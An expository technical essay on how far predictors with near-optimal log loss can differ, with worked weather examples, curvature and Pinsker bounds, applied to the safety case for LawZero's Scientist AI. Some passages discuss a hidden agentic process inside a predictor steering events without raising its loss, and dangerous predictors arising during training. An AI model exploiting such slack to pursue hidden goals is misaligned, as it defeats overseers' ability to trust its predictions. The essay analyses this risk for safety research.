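# How much predictors with near-optimal log loss can differ

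## Log loss, its unique optimum and the predictors just short of it

Log loss is the standard measure of error for probabilistic predictions. Forecasters use it to grade weather predictions, and developers use it to train large language models to predict the next word. The loss on a single case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in nats. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and it rains, the loss is 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.99 the loss would be 0.01, at 0.01 it would be 4.6, and at zero it would be infinite.

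Averaged over enough cases, log loss is lowest only when a predictor gives the true probabilities. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this fact. But training stops short of the minimum, and many predictors have a loss close to it. The more these predictors can differ from the best one and from each other, the weaker a low loss is as evidence that a predictor is safe to rely on.

### A forecaster and two kinds of morning

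Suppose 80% of mornings in a town are clear and 20% are overcast. It rains after 10% of clear mornings and 70% of overcast ones. The morning sky is the context x, the information the predictor can use. For a language model, the context would be the preceding text, and for a question-answering system, the query. Contexts come from a training distribution D, which here is 0.8 clear and 0.2 overcast. The target p is the true distribution of outcomes given the context, here the rain probabilities 0.1 and 0.7. A predictor q is any rule that assigns its own probabilities to the outcomes in each context.

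Suppose a forecaster gives rain 0.2 on clear mornings and 0.5 on overcast ones.

| Morning | Share of days | Chance of rain (target) | Chance of rain (forecaster) | Expected loss of target | Expected loss of forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| Overcast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| Average over days | | | | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.046 |

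Even the target has an expected log loss of 0.382 nats a day, because the rain is uncertain and no forecast can remove that uncertainty. The forecaster's excess loss, written ε, is its expected log loss minus this lowest possible value. Here ε is 0.046 nats a day.

The difference in each row is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p:

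KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ), summed over outcomes y.

For clear mornings, the KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.037. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.044, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences over outcomes. The forecaster's TV from the target is 0.1 on clear mornings and 0.2 on overcast ones. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella cares about TV, or something like it, but training uses only the loss.

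### Why the target is the only minimiser

Write L(q) for the expected log loss of q, an average over contexts x from D and over outcomes y from p(y | x). Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a set of statistics notes, identifies this quantity with the cross-entropy familiar from machine learning. Subtracting the target's own loss gives

L(q) − L(p) = average over x of Σ p(y | x) ln( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) = average over x of KL(p||q).

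So excess loss is exactly the average KL divergence from target to predictor. In the town, this average is 0.8 × 0.037 + 0.2 × 0.082 = 0.046, as before.

To see that the average cannot go below zero, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q/p for each outcome that can happen:

−KL(p||q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p's sum to one and the q's sum to at most one. Equality holds throughout only if q = p on every outcome. An average of non-negative terms is zero only if every term with positive weight is zero, so a predictor reaches the minimum only if it matches the target in every context that occurs.

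Statisticians call a scoring rule with a unique optimum of this kind strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say such rules encourage forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest, because a forecaster who reports anything other than her actual beliefs expects a worse score. Other rules besides log loss are strictly proper. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) explains that every proper scoring rule has its own divergence, which for log loss is KL.

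Log loss is the only proper scoring rule that is also local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. This holds where more than two outcomes are possible, and up to trivial rescaling. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) credits Bernardo and Smith with the argument for wanting a rule to be both proper and local. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) notes a drawback of locality, which is that the log score ignores the probabilities of events "that could have happened but did not". Suppose two forecasters give rain the same probability, but one splits the rest sensibly between sun and snow while the other puts it all on snow. If it rains, they get the same score. Only their average scores over many days separate them, and this happens slowly if snow is very rare.

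The proof covers only contexts that occur under D. If D never produces a foggy morning, the forecaster can make any prediction for foggy mornings and still achieve the optimal log loss.

### The near-optimal set

The near-optimal set at level ε contains every predictor whose excess loss is at most ε. By the identity above, these are the predictors whose KL divergence from the target, averaged over contexts, is at most ε, regardless of where the error falls.

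A second forecaster in the same town is exactly right on clear mornings but gives rain a probability of 0.37 on overcast ones, calling them probably dry when rain follows seven times in ten. The KL divergence on overcast mornings is 0.224, so the excess loss is 0.2 × 0.224, or 0.045, slightly below the first forecaster's 0.046. Both forecasters are in the near-optimal set at ε = 0.046, and someone who had only their average scores would pick the second.

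Strict propriety guarantees that the loss rises as a predictor moves away from the target (in contexts that occur), but not how fast. Guaranteeing a rate would take a stronger property, such as strong convexity. The forecasters can estimate their own losses, 0.428 and 0.427, from their records, but not the 0.382 that perfect forecasts would have scored, because that depends on the true probabilities, which nobody has. So often nobody knows ε, only that it is positive.

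### Scientist AI and Requirement 3.34

The size of the set of near-optimal predictors matters a good deal to any safety case that starts from the optimum, such as the one for Scientist AI. This is a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that its premise is that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05. The training data separates established facts from records that somebody claimed something, so that training does not push the Predictor to repeat a claim merely because people make it often. Training also does not reward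 the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor controls what is released, using the Predictor's own estimates of harm as a guardrail. LawZero describes the design as work in progress.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior: start with prior probabilities over possible explanations of the world, then reweight them by how well each accounts for a fixed dataset. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write Pₙ for the posterior after n observations and state what training must aim at in their Requirement 3.34. Training must optimise a non-negative objective J with

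J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Excess log loss meets the requirement, although the requirement does not name log loss. This follows from the identity proved above, with Pₙ in place of p, provided that training gives every query some weight and the posterior is defined on every query. So whatever is true of near-optimal sets under log loss is true of at least one natural way to meet the requirement.

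*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which gives an earlier account of the design, warns that if several answers were equally correct, a hidden agentic process inside the network could choose among them to steer events without increasing the loss. Ordinary training leaves room for this. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, maximum likelihood does not penalize a network for assigning all its probability to the other, whereas the posterior has to average over both.

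Self-fulfilling forecasts are a harder case. A published forecast of a bank run might cause the run, while a forecast of calm might prevent it, in which case either forecast would prove right. Bengio and colleagues keep the target unique by having the Predictor instead estimate what would happen if the system released a given number. The surrounding code then chooses which number to release.

The optimum is still not unique in one case, when the condition in a query has probability zero. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. The 2025 paper proposes refusing such queries, along with those whose condition is merely very improbable.

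Once those exceptions are dealt with, the optimum is unique, so no other predictor, including one with a hidden goal, can match its loss. This is useful, but training does not reach the optimum. In the formal set-up, trainable Predictors give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, while the posterior may be exactly 1 for a proven theorem or 0 for a contradiction. If the queries include even one such case, every trainable Predictor has positive loss. The requirement is therefore that predictors whose loss goes to zero converge to Pₙ on each query, but it does not specify how fast.

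Bengio and colleagues note that the exact minimum is honest and say the remaining question is "whether training can pass through dangerous positive-loss Predictors" on the way there. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make much the same point in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. Neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal end point has coherent goals, so the difficulty is what the network might pick up in between. An appendix to the formal paper proves safety in the limit, given accurate convergence and a guardrail that would be adequate if it ran on the true posterior. Short of the limit, the paper's main theorem relies on dangerous Predictors being rare within each loss band, a set of predictors with nearly equal training loss.

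### Where the positive loss comes from

A predictor can fall short of the optimum because it has too little data, too little computation, or too small a model class (the set of predictors it could become). People often conflate these causes, which is a mistake in the case of Scientist AI.

Suppose the true chance of rain on an overcast morning is 0.7, but the forecaster's records hold ten overcast mornings with only five followed by rain. This happens about one time in ten. A forecaster who copies the observed frequency predicts 0.5, which has an excess log loss of 0.082 nats on average for every later overcast morning. If the target is instead a Bayesian posterior, with a prior that treats every possible rain rate as equally likely, the posterior probability of rain after those ten mornings is exactly 0.5, and the same forecast has no excess loss.

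In Scientist AI, a shortage of data changes the target, Pₙ, rather than making J positive. Bengio and colleagues state that training approaches Pₙ "with more compute, not more data", and that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ itself recognises the relevant hazards. A Predictor can therefore have J near zero and still be badly wrong about the world without being dishonest.

A limited model class puts a floor under the loss. If the town's forecaster must give one number for all mornings, the best choice is 0.22, the overall frequency of rain, and the excess loss is 0.145 nats however long the training runs. A neural network too small to represent the posterior is in the same position. (A prior that leaves out the correct explanation of the world is a different failure. Like missing data, it corrupts the target, which is why Bengio and colleagues separately require that at least one correct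 model be in the running.)

The shortfall from limited computation is the one that more training can reduce. The 2025 paper calls the result "computational uncertainty" and says it can arise in two ways. The system may find roughly the right theory but get some details slightly wrong, or it may miss a good theory altogether because its search never reached it. The paper suggests confidence intervals and cautious thresholds to deal with errors of detail. It acknowledges that no feasible method guarantees against missing a good theory, which seems to me the more worrying problem.

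### Four ways to measure the set

How large the near-optimal set is depends on what one measures, and four measures matter here.

The simplest measure is the total variation (TV) distance between a predictor's probabilities and the target's, averaged over contexts. The first forecaster's average distance is 0.12 and the second's is 0.066, although the second makes the largest single error.

Two predictors can be a small distance apart and still give very different odds for an improbable outcome. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand differ by less than 0.001, but the odds differ by a factor of about a hundred. The Scientist AI guardrail compares log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), so a probability error this small could change its decision.

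Errors on rare inputs also have little effect on average loss. The second forecaster's mistake raises the average only slightly because just one morning in five is overcast. If only one in a thousand were, the same mistake would add 0.0002 nats, but the forecast on that morning would be just as wrong.

The last measure is volume, the share of near-optimal predictors that have some property, such as being dangerous. This share can be tiny even when some near-optimal predictors are terrible. Hopes for Scientist AI depend largely on this measure. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so training is unlikely to land on one by accident.

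## Where expected log loss is flat

How much predictors with nearly the same loss can differ depends on how quickly the loss rises with distance from the target. A predictor with a small excess loss must be close to the target if the loss rises quickly in every direction, but it can be far from the target in a direction where the loss is almost flat.

The second derivative of the loss, its curvature, measures this. A function is strictly convex if it curves upward along every line, so it has at most one minimum. It is strongly convex if it curves upward by at least some fixed amount m everywhere. With several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses the standard definition, that the Hessian is at least m times the identity matrix at every point, for some m above zero.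 In other words, the curvature along any direction of unit length is at least m. Strong convexity then gives

excess loss ≥ (m/2) × (distance from the minimum)²,

so a predictor within ε of the best loss lies within √(2ε/m) of the target.

Strict convexity alone does not determine how far a predictor with near-optimal loss can be from the optimum. The functions x² and x⁴ are both strictly convex, with a minimum of zero at x = 0. But x² is below 10⁻⁸ only when x is within 0.0001 of zero, while x⁴ is below 10⁻⁸ whenever x is within 0.01 of zero.

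The inequality above is called quadratic growth. It is weaker than strong convexity, because a function can satisfy it and still have flat stretches away from its minimum.

Whether expected log loss is strictly but not strongly convex when outcomes are nearly certain depends on the coordinates. A predictor has the same loss whether we describe it by its probabilities or by its log-odds, but the distance between two predictors and the curvature of the loss both depend on the description.

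### Probabilities of two outcomes

Take a single context, and let p be the true probability of rain and q the predictor's. The expected loss and its second derivative are

L(q) = −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q)

L″(q) = p/q² + (1−p)/(1−q)².

Neither q nor 1−q exceeds one, so dividing by their squares cannot make either term smaller. Hence L″ ≥ p + (1−p) = 1. The loss is strongly convex with m = 1 whatever the value of p, and the slogan is false here. A predictor with excess loss ε in this context has a probability error of at most √(2ε). (Pinsker's inequality, which comes in the next section, halves this.)

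Expected log loss is most sensitive to small forecast errors near certainty. When the forecast q equals the true probability p, the curvature is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 for an even chance and about 1,000 for p = 0.999. If rain is certain, the loss is −ln q, which has its minimum at q = 1 but still has a slope of −1 there, so the excess loss grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square. Predicting 0.99 for certain rain adds 0.01 nats of expected loss, while an error of the same size at an even chance adds only 0.0002.

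### Probabilities of three or more outcomes

With more outcomes, the expected loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Each term involves only one of the q's, so the Hessian is diagonal:

Hessian = diag(pᵢ/qᵢ²).

Because the probabilities must sum to one, the only relevant directions move probability from some outcomes to others. The curvature of expected log loss along such a direction v is Σ pᵢvᵢ²/qᵢ². This can be tiny if v moves probability between two outcomes that are very improbable under p.

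Suppose tomorrow will bring ordinary weather, a tornado or volcanic ash, with the tornado and the ash each having a chance δ of one in a million. A forecaster assigns 0.99 to ordinary weather and 0.005 to each of the others. The curvature for moving probability between tornado and ash is 10⁻⁶/0.005² = 0.04, well below the guaranteed minimum of 1 in the two-outcome case. Moving 0.004 from ash to the tornado adds about one millionth of a nat to the expected loss. Moving 0.004 from ordinary weather to the tornado instead adds 0.004 nats, about four thousand times as much.

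The curvature in this direction is low because the forecaster gives both the tornado and the ash 5,000 times too much probability. If the forecaster gave them their true chances, the curvature would be δ/δ², or a million. It can also be even lower. For a (very bad) forecaster who splits nearly all the probability between tornado and ash, it is 4 × 10⁻⁶. So no useful m holds for all predictors.

If the tornado and the ash are impossible, so that δ = 0, the loss is −ln q₁, where q₁ is the forecast probability of ordinary weather. The loss doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability. It is 0.01005 nats everywhere on the line from (0.99, 0.01, 0) to (0.99, 0, 0.01), so it is not strictly convex. The minimiser is still unique, because the loss is zero only when q₁ = 1, which leaves no probability for the other outcomes. The loss also still grows at least quadratically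 with total variation distance from the target, because that distance is 1 − q₁ and −ln q₁ is never less than 1 − q₁.

Flatness between improbable outcomes therefore allows only a small error in total variation, because the forecaster has only 0.01 of probability to move. It allows a much larger error in the relative odds of the two outcomes, which in the example went from 1:1 to 9:1 while expected log loss rose by a millionth of a nat.

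### Log-odds

Neural networks usually compute a score zᵢ for each outcome, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, qᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). For two outcomes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. In these coordinates the expected loss is

L(z) = ln Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ pᵢzᵢ.

Its slope in zᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, and differentiating again gives

Hessian = diag(q) − qqᵀ,

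with qᵢ(1−qᵢ) on the diagonal and −qᵢqⱼ elsewhere. The target p has dropped out, so the curvature depends only on the predictor's own confidence.

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) derives that the curvature along a direction v equals the variance of vᵢ, with the outcome i drawn from q. The variance is zero if all the vᵢ are equal, which corresponds to raising every logit by the same amount and changes no prediction. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) gives this flat direction as the reason log loss is convex but not strongly convex in the logits. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that, for a linear classifier, the loss is strictly convex once these shifts are excluded.

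Expected log loss can also be flat for a less harmless reason. If q puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the variance is close to zero in every direction. For two outcomes, the curvature in log-odds is q(1−q). At a perfect forecast, this is the reciprocal of the curvature in probability.

| Log-odds of target | Probability | Curvature in probability | Curvature in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
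| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 0.000045 |

As a function of the predicted log-odds, expected log loss is flatter when the true probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 1/2. If the true log-odds are 10, a predictor that gives 8 has an excess loss of 0.0002 nats. If the true log-odds are 0, a predictor that gives 2 is also off by 2, but its excess loss is 0.43 nats, about two thousand times as much.

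Bounding the logits restores strong convexity, but the guaranteed curvature can be very small. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proves that if no logit exceeds B in absolute value and there are k outcomes, the curvature is at least exp(−2B)/k (ignoring shifts that add the same constant to every logit). For a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens and logits of up to 10, this guarantees a curvature of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) also assumes bounded logits in its guarantee of how fast a predictor of advertising responses can learn from group totals. When the true distribution is among the candidate predictors, the number of examples needed for this guarantee grows roughly in inverse proportion to the curvature.

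If an outcome is certain, the target has infinite log-odds. With s for the log-odds, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−s)), which is strictly convex but keeps falling as s grows, so no finite s minimises it. This happens for a trainable Predictor in Scientist AI when the posterior gives a proven theorem a probability of 1. Training also slows down as s grows. Many proofs that gradient descent converges quickly require the squared slope to stay above some fixed fraction of the excess loss. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* shows that here the ratio of squared slope to excess loss shrinks towards zero like exp(−s). At log-odds of 10, the ratio is 0.000045.

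A penalty on large weights would add the missing curvature. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* proves that a squared penalty with coefficient λ makes the loss of a linear classifier strongly convex, with m = λ. This makes the minimum easier to find, but the penalty also moves it away from the true probability. In the simplest such classifier, the single weight is the log-odds itself. If the outcome is certain and λ = 0.01, the best log-odds are about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.966 rather than 1.

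The loss is not, however, convex in the weights of a deep network. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, study the transformer, the design behind most language models. To show that its minimisers are stable, they have to add assumptions about how the loss behaves, and they note that the architecture alone does not imply these.

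### Many contexts

With several contexts, training averages the loss over them, weighting each by D(x), which multiplies the curvature in each context by D(x). In the town with two kinds of morning, the curvature at the target is 0.8 × 11.1 = 8.9 for the clear-morning forecast and 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.95 for the overcast-morning forecast. The loss is about nine times flatter for overcast mornings, mostly because they are less frequent.

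With two outcomes, the bound on the error in context x becomes √(2ε/D(x)). If the excess loss is one millionth of a nat, the predicted probability is within 0.045 of the true probability in a context that makes up a thousandth of the training distribution. In a context that makes up a millionth, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Scientist AI has an enormous number of contexts. Bengio and colleagues define its queries as a countable family of bounded token length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If all of them were queries, at least one would have a weight of about 10⁻⁹⁴ or less. The whole family would still have a positive m in probability coordinates, but it would be far too small to use. An infinite family would have no positive m, because infinitely many weights that sum to one must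 get arbitrarily close to zero. The formal design requires safety-relevant queries to have at least a minimum share of the training weight, but that minimum applies to all of them together, and any one of them can have far less.

Predictions can therefore converge on every query without ever being accurate on all queries at once. Suppose the queries are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, query k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, and the right answer to each is 0.99. Suppose also that after t rounds of training, the predictor is exactly right on every query except number t, to which it answers 0.01. Its excess loss is 4.5 × 2⁻ᵗ nats, which goes to zero. The prediction for each query k converges because it is wrong only in round k, but in every round the prediction for one query is off by 0.98.

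Actual training would not behave this way, but Requirement 3.34 allows it because it requires only convergence on each query. For deployment, Bengio and colleagues instead assume that the share of queries with more than a small permitted error goes to zero as training continues, while the permitted error also shrinks. The example satisfies this too, as long as later queries are also rare in deployment. They describe their guarantee as distributional and accept that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries.

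### Belief updates that diverge while predictions agree

The flatness in log-odds also lets two predictors process evidence differently while their predictions become almost identical. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* for a simple tracking problem. A machine is in one of K hidden states, such as normal, overheated or failed. At each step it switches to another state with a small probability s, and a sensor gives a noisy reading that depends on the state. An observer has to keep its probability for each state up to date.

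Exact Bayesian updating has two parts. The observer first allows for a possible switch, by moving a little probability from each state to the others, and then adds the evidence from the new reading. Wen and colleagues compare this with a cheaper rule, which they call a radial filter. It treats the evidence in the same way, but allows for switches by shrinking all the logits (after subtracting their average) by one common factor. The factor depends on how confident the observer already is, and it keeps overall confidence below a ceiling

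L = ln( (K−1)(1−s)/s ).

This is the log-odds that a machine stayed in the same state rather than moving to one particular other state. L grows without limit as switches become rarer.

The first theorem compares how the two rules adjust once for a possible switch, starting from logits of L/4 for one state, −L/4 for another and zero for the rest. As the switch probability s goes to zero, the difference between the two rules' log-odds for those two states grows without limit, to about 0.038 × L. Yet the KL divergence between the resulting predictions goes to zero. With two states and a switch probability of one in a million, L is 13.8. Exact updating then gives log-odds of 6.91 and the approximate rule gives 6.38, for a KL divergence of 0.00016 nats.

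The gap has no upper limit in theory, but it grows very slowly as s shrinks, because L grows only with the logarithm of 1/s. For the two rules to differ by 10 in log-odds from this starting point, the switch probability would have to be around 10⁻¹¹⁵.

A second theorem shows that the agreement is not peculiar to one chosen starting point. If both rules begin with no information and receive the same readings, over a number of steps that grows in proportion to ln(1/s), the expected KL divergence between their final beliefs also goes to zero. The proof has two parts:

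- Most of the time the machine does not switch at all during those steps. Both rules then become confident in the true state, and the curvature of the loss between their two sets of logits becomes exponentially small.
- Occasionally the machine does switch, or the sensor noise is unusually large. The KL divergence can then be substantial, but it never exceeds 2L, and such cases become rare faster than L grows.

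Wen and colleagues illustrate the effect of confidence with logits of (10, 0, −10) and (6, 0, −6). Both put nearly all the probability on the first state, and the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.002 nats. Moving from (2, 0, −2) to (−2, 0, 2) also lowers the first logit by 4 and raises the third by 4, but it reverses the preferred state, and the KL divergence is 3.4 nats.

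In simulations with two, four and eight states, the internal distance grew and the KL divergence fell, as the theorems predict. The evidence from trained models is weak. Wen and colleagues trained networks on the two-state problem at six switch rates and tested whether the networks closed at least half of the gap between a deliberately limited baseline and the rule that needs less computation. They decided in advance that success meant doing this at five of the six rates. The main architecture, a pair of Mamba blocks (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), did so at four rates, and at only two on much longer sequences. They conclude that they have not established that the mechanism carries over to learned models.

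Some of the simpler rules also did well on short sequences, including one with no limit on confidence. On sequences of 2,048 steps, with a switch probability of 1/256, that rule had a KL divergence of 5.5 nats from exact updating, because its confidence grew so high that it adjusted far too slowly after a switch. So an internal difference that barely raises expected log loss on one distribution of inputs can raise it greatly on another.

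### Similar predictions from different representations

Many models, including most language models, compute their logits as inner products between a vector representing the input (the embedding) and a vector for each possible output (the unembedding). Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that models with almost the same probabilities need not have almost the same embeddings in this sense, however small the KL divergence between them.

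Their construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length ρ, and in which each input's embedding is closest in angle to the correct label's unembedding. To build a second model, they shuffle the unembeddings among the labels and move the embeddings so that each makes the same angle with its own label's unembedding as before. Inputs labelled "truck" might lie next to those labelled "ship" in one model and next to those labelled "horse" in the other. As they increase ρ, both models become more certain of the same labels, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero, but the embeddings don't change. In their simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while a correlation score that would be 1 for linearly related embeddings stayed at about 0.001.

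The two models differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels, and as ρ grows, both give those labels almost no probability. This is similar to the tornado and ash example, except that the models here differ in the whole geometry of their embeddings rather than in a single ratio. As a corollary, on data with one right label per input, two models can both have a log loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have unrelated embeddings.

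Their experiment on real images is less conclusive. Two networks trained identically on CIFAR-10 images had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a correlation score of 0.55, and the truck cluster had different neighbors in each. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions differed considerably, whereas the theorem concerns models with nearly identical predictions. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, so the worst case may become less typical as models grow.

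A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, finds a condition under which a small KL divergence does control the logits. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ, with τ below one third, then

average squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

With 50,000 labels, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound allows a logit distance of about 150. The paper states that the bound gives no meaningful control in typical cases.

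They also tested this in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On a set of bird images, students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher matched its labels well. But a linear classifier applied to their embeddings did barely better than chance at recovering attributes, such as the colour of a bird's crest, that could be recovered from the teacher's embeddings. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information. On two of the three datasets, they also ended up with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the latter had not reached the lowest KL they could have. This is what one would expect if the loss had become too flat for training to reduce it further, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

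## How far apart near-optimal predictors can be on average

Predictors with near-optimal expected log loss assign similar probabilities on average. If a predictor's excess loss is 0.0001 nats, its average total variation distance from the target is at most 0.0071, regardless of the number of outcomes. Two such predictors can still differ greatly in their log-odds, or in how they represent their inputs, because the loss has flat directions.

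This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions p and q:

KL(p||q) ≥ 2 × TV(p, q)², or equivalently TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2).

On overcast mornings, the first forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance at 0.203, and the actual distance is 0.2. On clear mornings, the bound is about 0.14 and the actual distance is 0.1.

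### Why Pinsker's inequality survives the missing curvature

With two outcomes, we can prove the bound by fixing the true probability p and moving the forecast q away from it. The slope of the KL divergence in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the slope is at least 4(q − p) when q is above p, and the case below p is symmetric. Adding up the slope from p to q gives a divergence of at least 2(q − p)².

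With more outcomes, it is easier to start from the negative entropy, F(p) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This is a convex function, and KL(p||q) is the height of F at p above the tangent to F at q. By Taylor's theorem, that height is

KL(p||q) = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/γᵢ,

where γ is some distribution on the straight line between p and q. Because the γᵢ sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the sum on the right at least (Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|)², which is (2 TV)². Half of that is 2 TV². Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, use essentially this argument for a whole family of losses that includes log loss.

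The proof uses the curvature of F, whereas the flatness described earlier is in the expected loss as a function of q. The negative entropy has curvature 1/γᵢ in the direction of outcome i, which is at least 1 and is largest for improbable outcomes. F is therefore strongly convex with m = 1 when we measure distance by the sum of absolute differences.

So log loss has quadratic growth around the target even where it lacks strong convexity. Its flat stretches lie away from the minimum, so a predictor on one of them already has some excess loss. In the tornado and ash example, nearly all the excess loss comes from giving the two events too much probability, and very little from how the forecaster divides it between them.

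Losses with this kind of growth are called strongly proper. In *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018) call a two-outcome loss λ-strongly proper if the excess loss is always at least (λ/2)(q − p)². Under mild conditions, this holds exactly when the lowest achievable expected loss, as a function of p, has curvature of magnitude at least λ. For log loss, that function is the entropy, whose curvature has magnitude 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. Setting λ = 4 gives Pinsker's inequality again.

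### From one context to the average

Excess loss ε is the KL divergence averaged over contexts, so Pinsker's inequality applies in each context and the results can then be averaged:

average TV ≤ average of √(KL/2) ≤ √(ε/2).

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Each predictor in the near-optimal set is therefore within √(ε/2) of the target on average, so any two are within 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε) of each other on average.

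| Excess loss ε (nats) | Average TV to target, at most | Average TV between two predictors, at most | Average TV to target if every outcome is certain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.00995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0071 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00071 | 0.0014 | 0.000001 |

The square root makes progress expensive: reducing the guaranteed distance tenfold takes a hundredfold reduction in excess loss.

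These bounds are nearly exact when the outcome is a fair coin toss in every context. At ε = 0.01, one predictor can assign heads a probability of about 0.43 and another about 0.57. Each is 0.0704 from the target, and the bound is 0.0707.

These bounds are looser when the error is concentrated. If a predictor is exactly right except in a fraction f of contexts, then by the same argument the average distance is at most √(fε/2). The second forecaster in the town errs only on overcast mornings, so f = 0.2 and the bound is 0.067, close to the actual average of 0.066. If the error were spread over all mornings with the same excess loss, the bound would be 0.15. So for a given excess loss, average distance tends to be smallest when the errors are concentrated, which makes it a poor indicator of large errors on a few inputs.

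Average distance is a good guide to the quality of ordinary decisions, though. Suppose someone uses the predictor's probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, where losses lie between 0 and 1. She misjudges each action's expected loss by at most the TV distance, so her choice is worse than the best action by at most twice that distance. Averaged over contexts, this gap is at most √(2ε). *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) derives the bound of twice the TV distance for the special case of guessing the most probable outcome. At ε = 10⁻⁴, guessing from the predictor's probabilities raises the average error rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

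The restriction on costs matters because if the worst outcome costs a million times as much, the guarantee on expected cost is a million times weaker. Guarantees can also be weak for performance measures that focus on a rare class. Kotłowski and Dembczyński bound the shortfall in the F₁ score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive cases found. For log loss, with the best alarm threshold, their bound is (2/P)√(ε/2), where P is the fraction of cases that are positive. If one case in a hundred is positive and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1.4, which guarantees nothing because the score cannot exceed 1.

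For language models, the possible difference also depends on whether a prediction covers one token or a whole passage. Developers usually report loss per token, but KL divergence adds up along a text. An excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats per token gives a KL divergence of 0.1 nats over a 1,000-token passage. The model's probability for an event that depends on the whole passage, such as whether a story ends happily, could then be off by as much as 0.22.

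### Smaller errors near certainty

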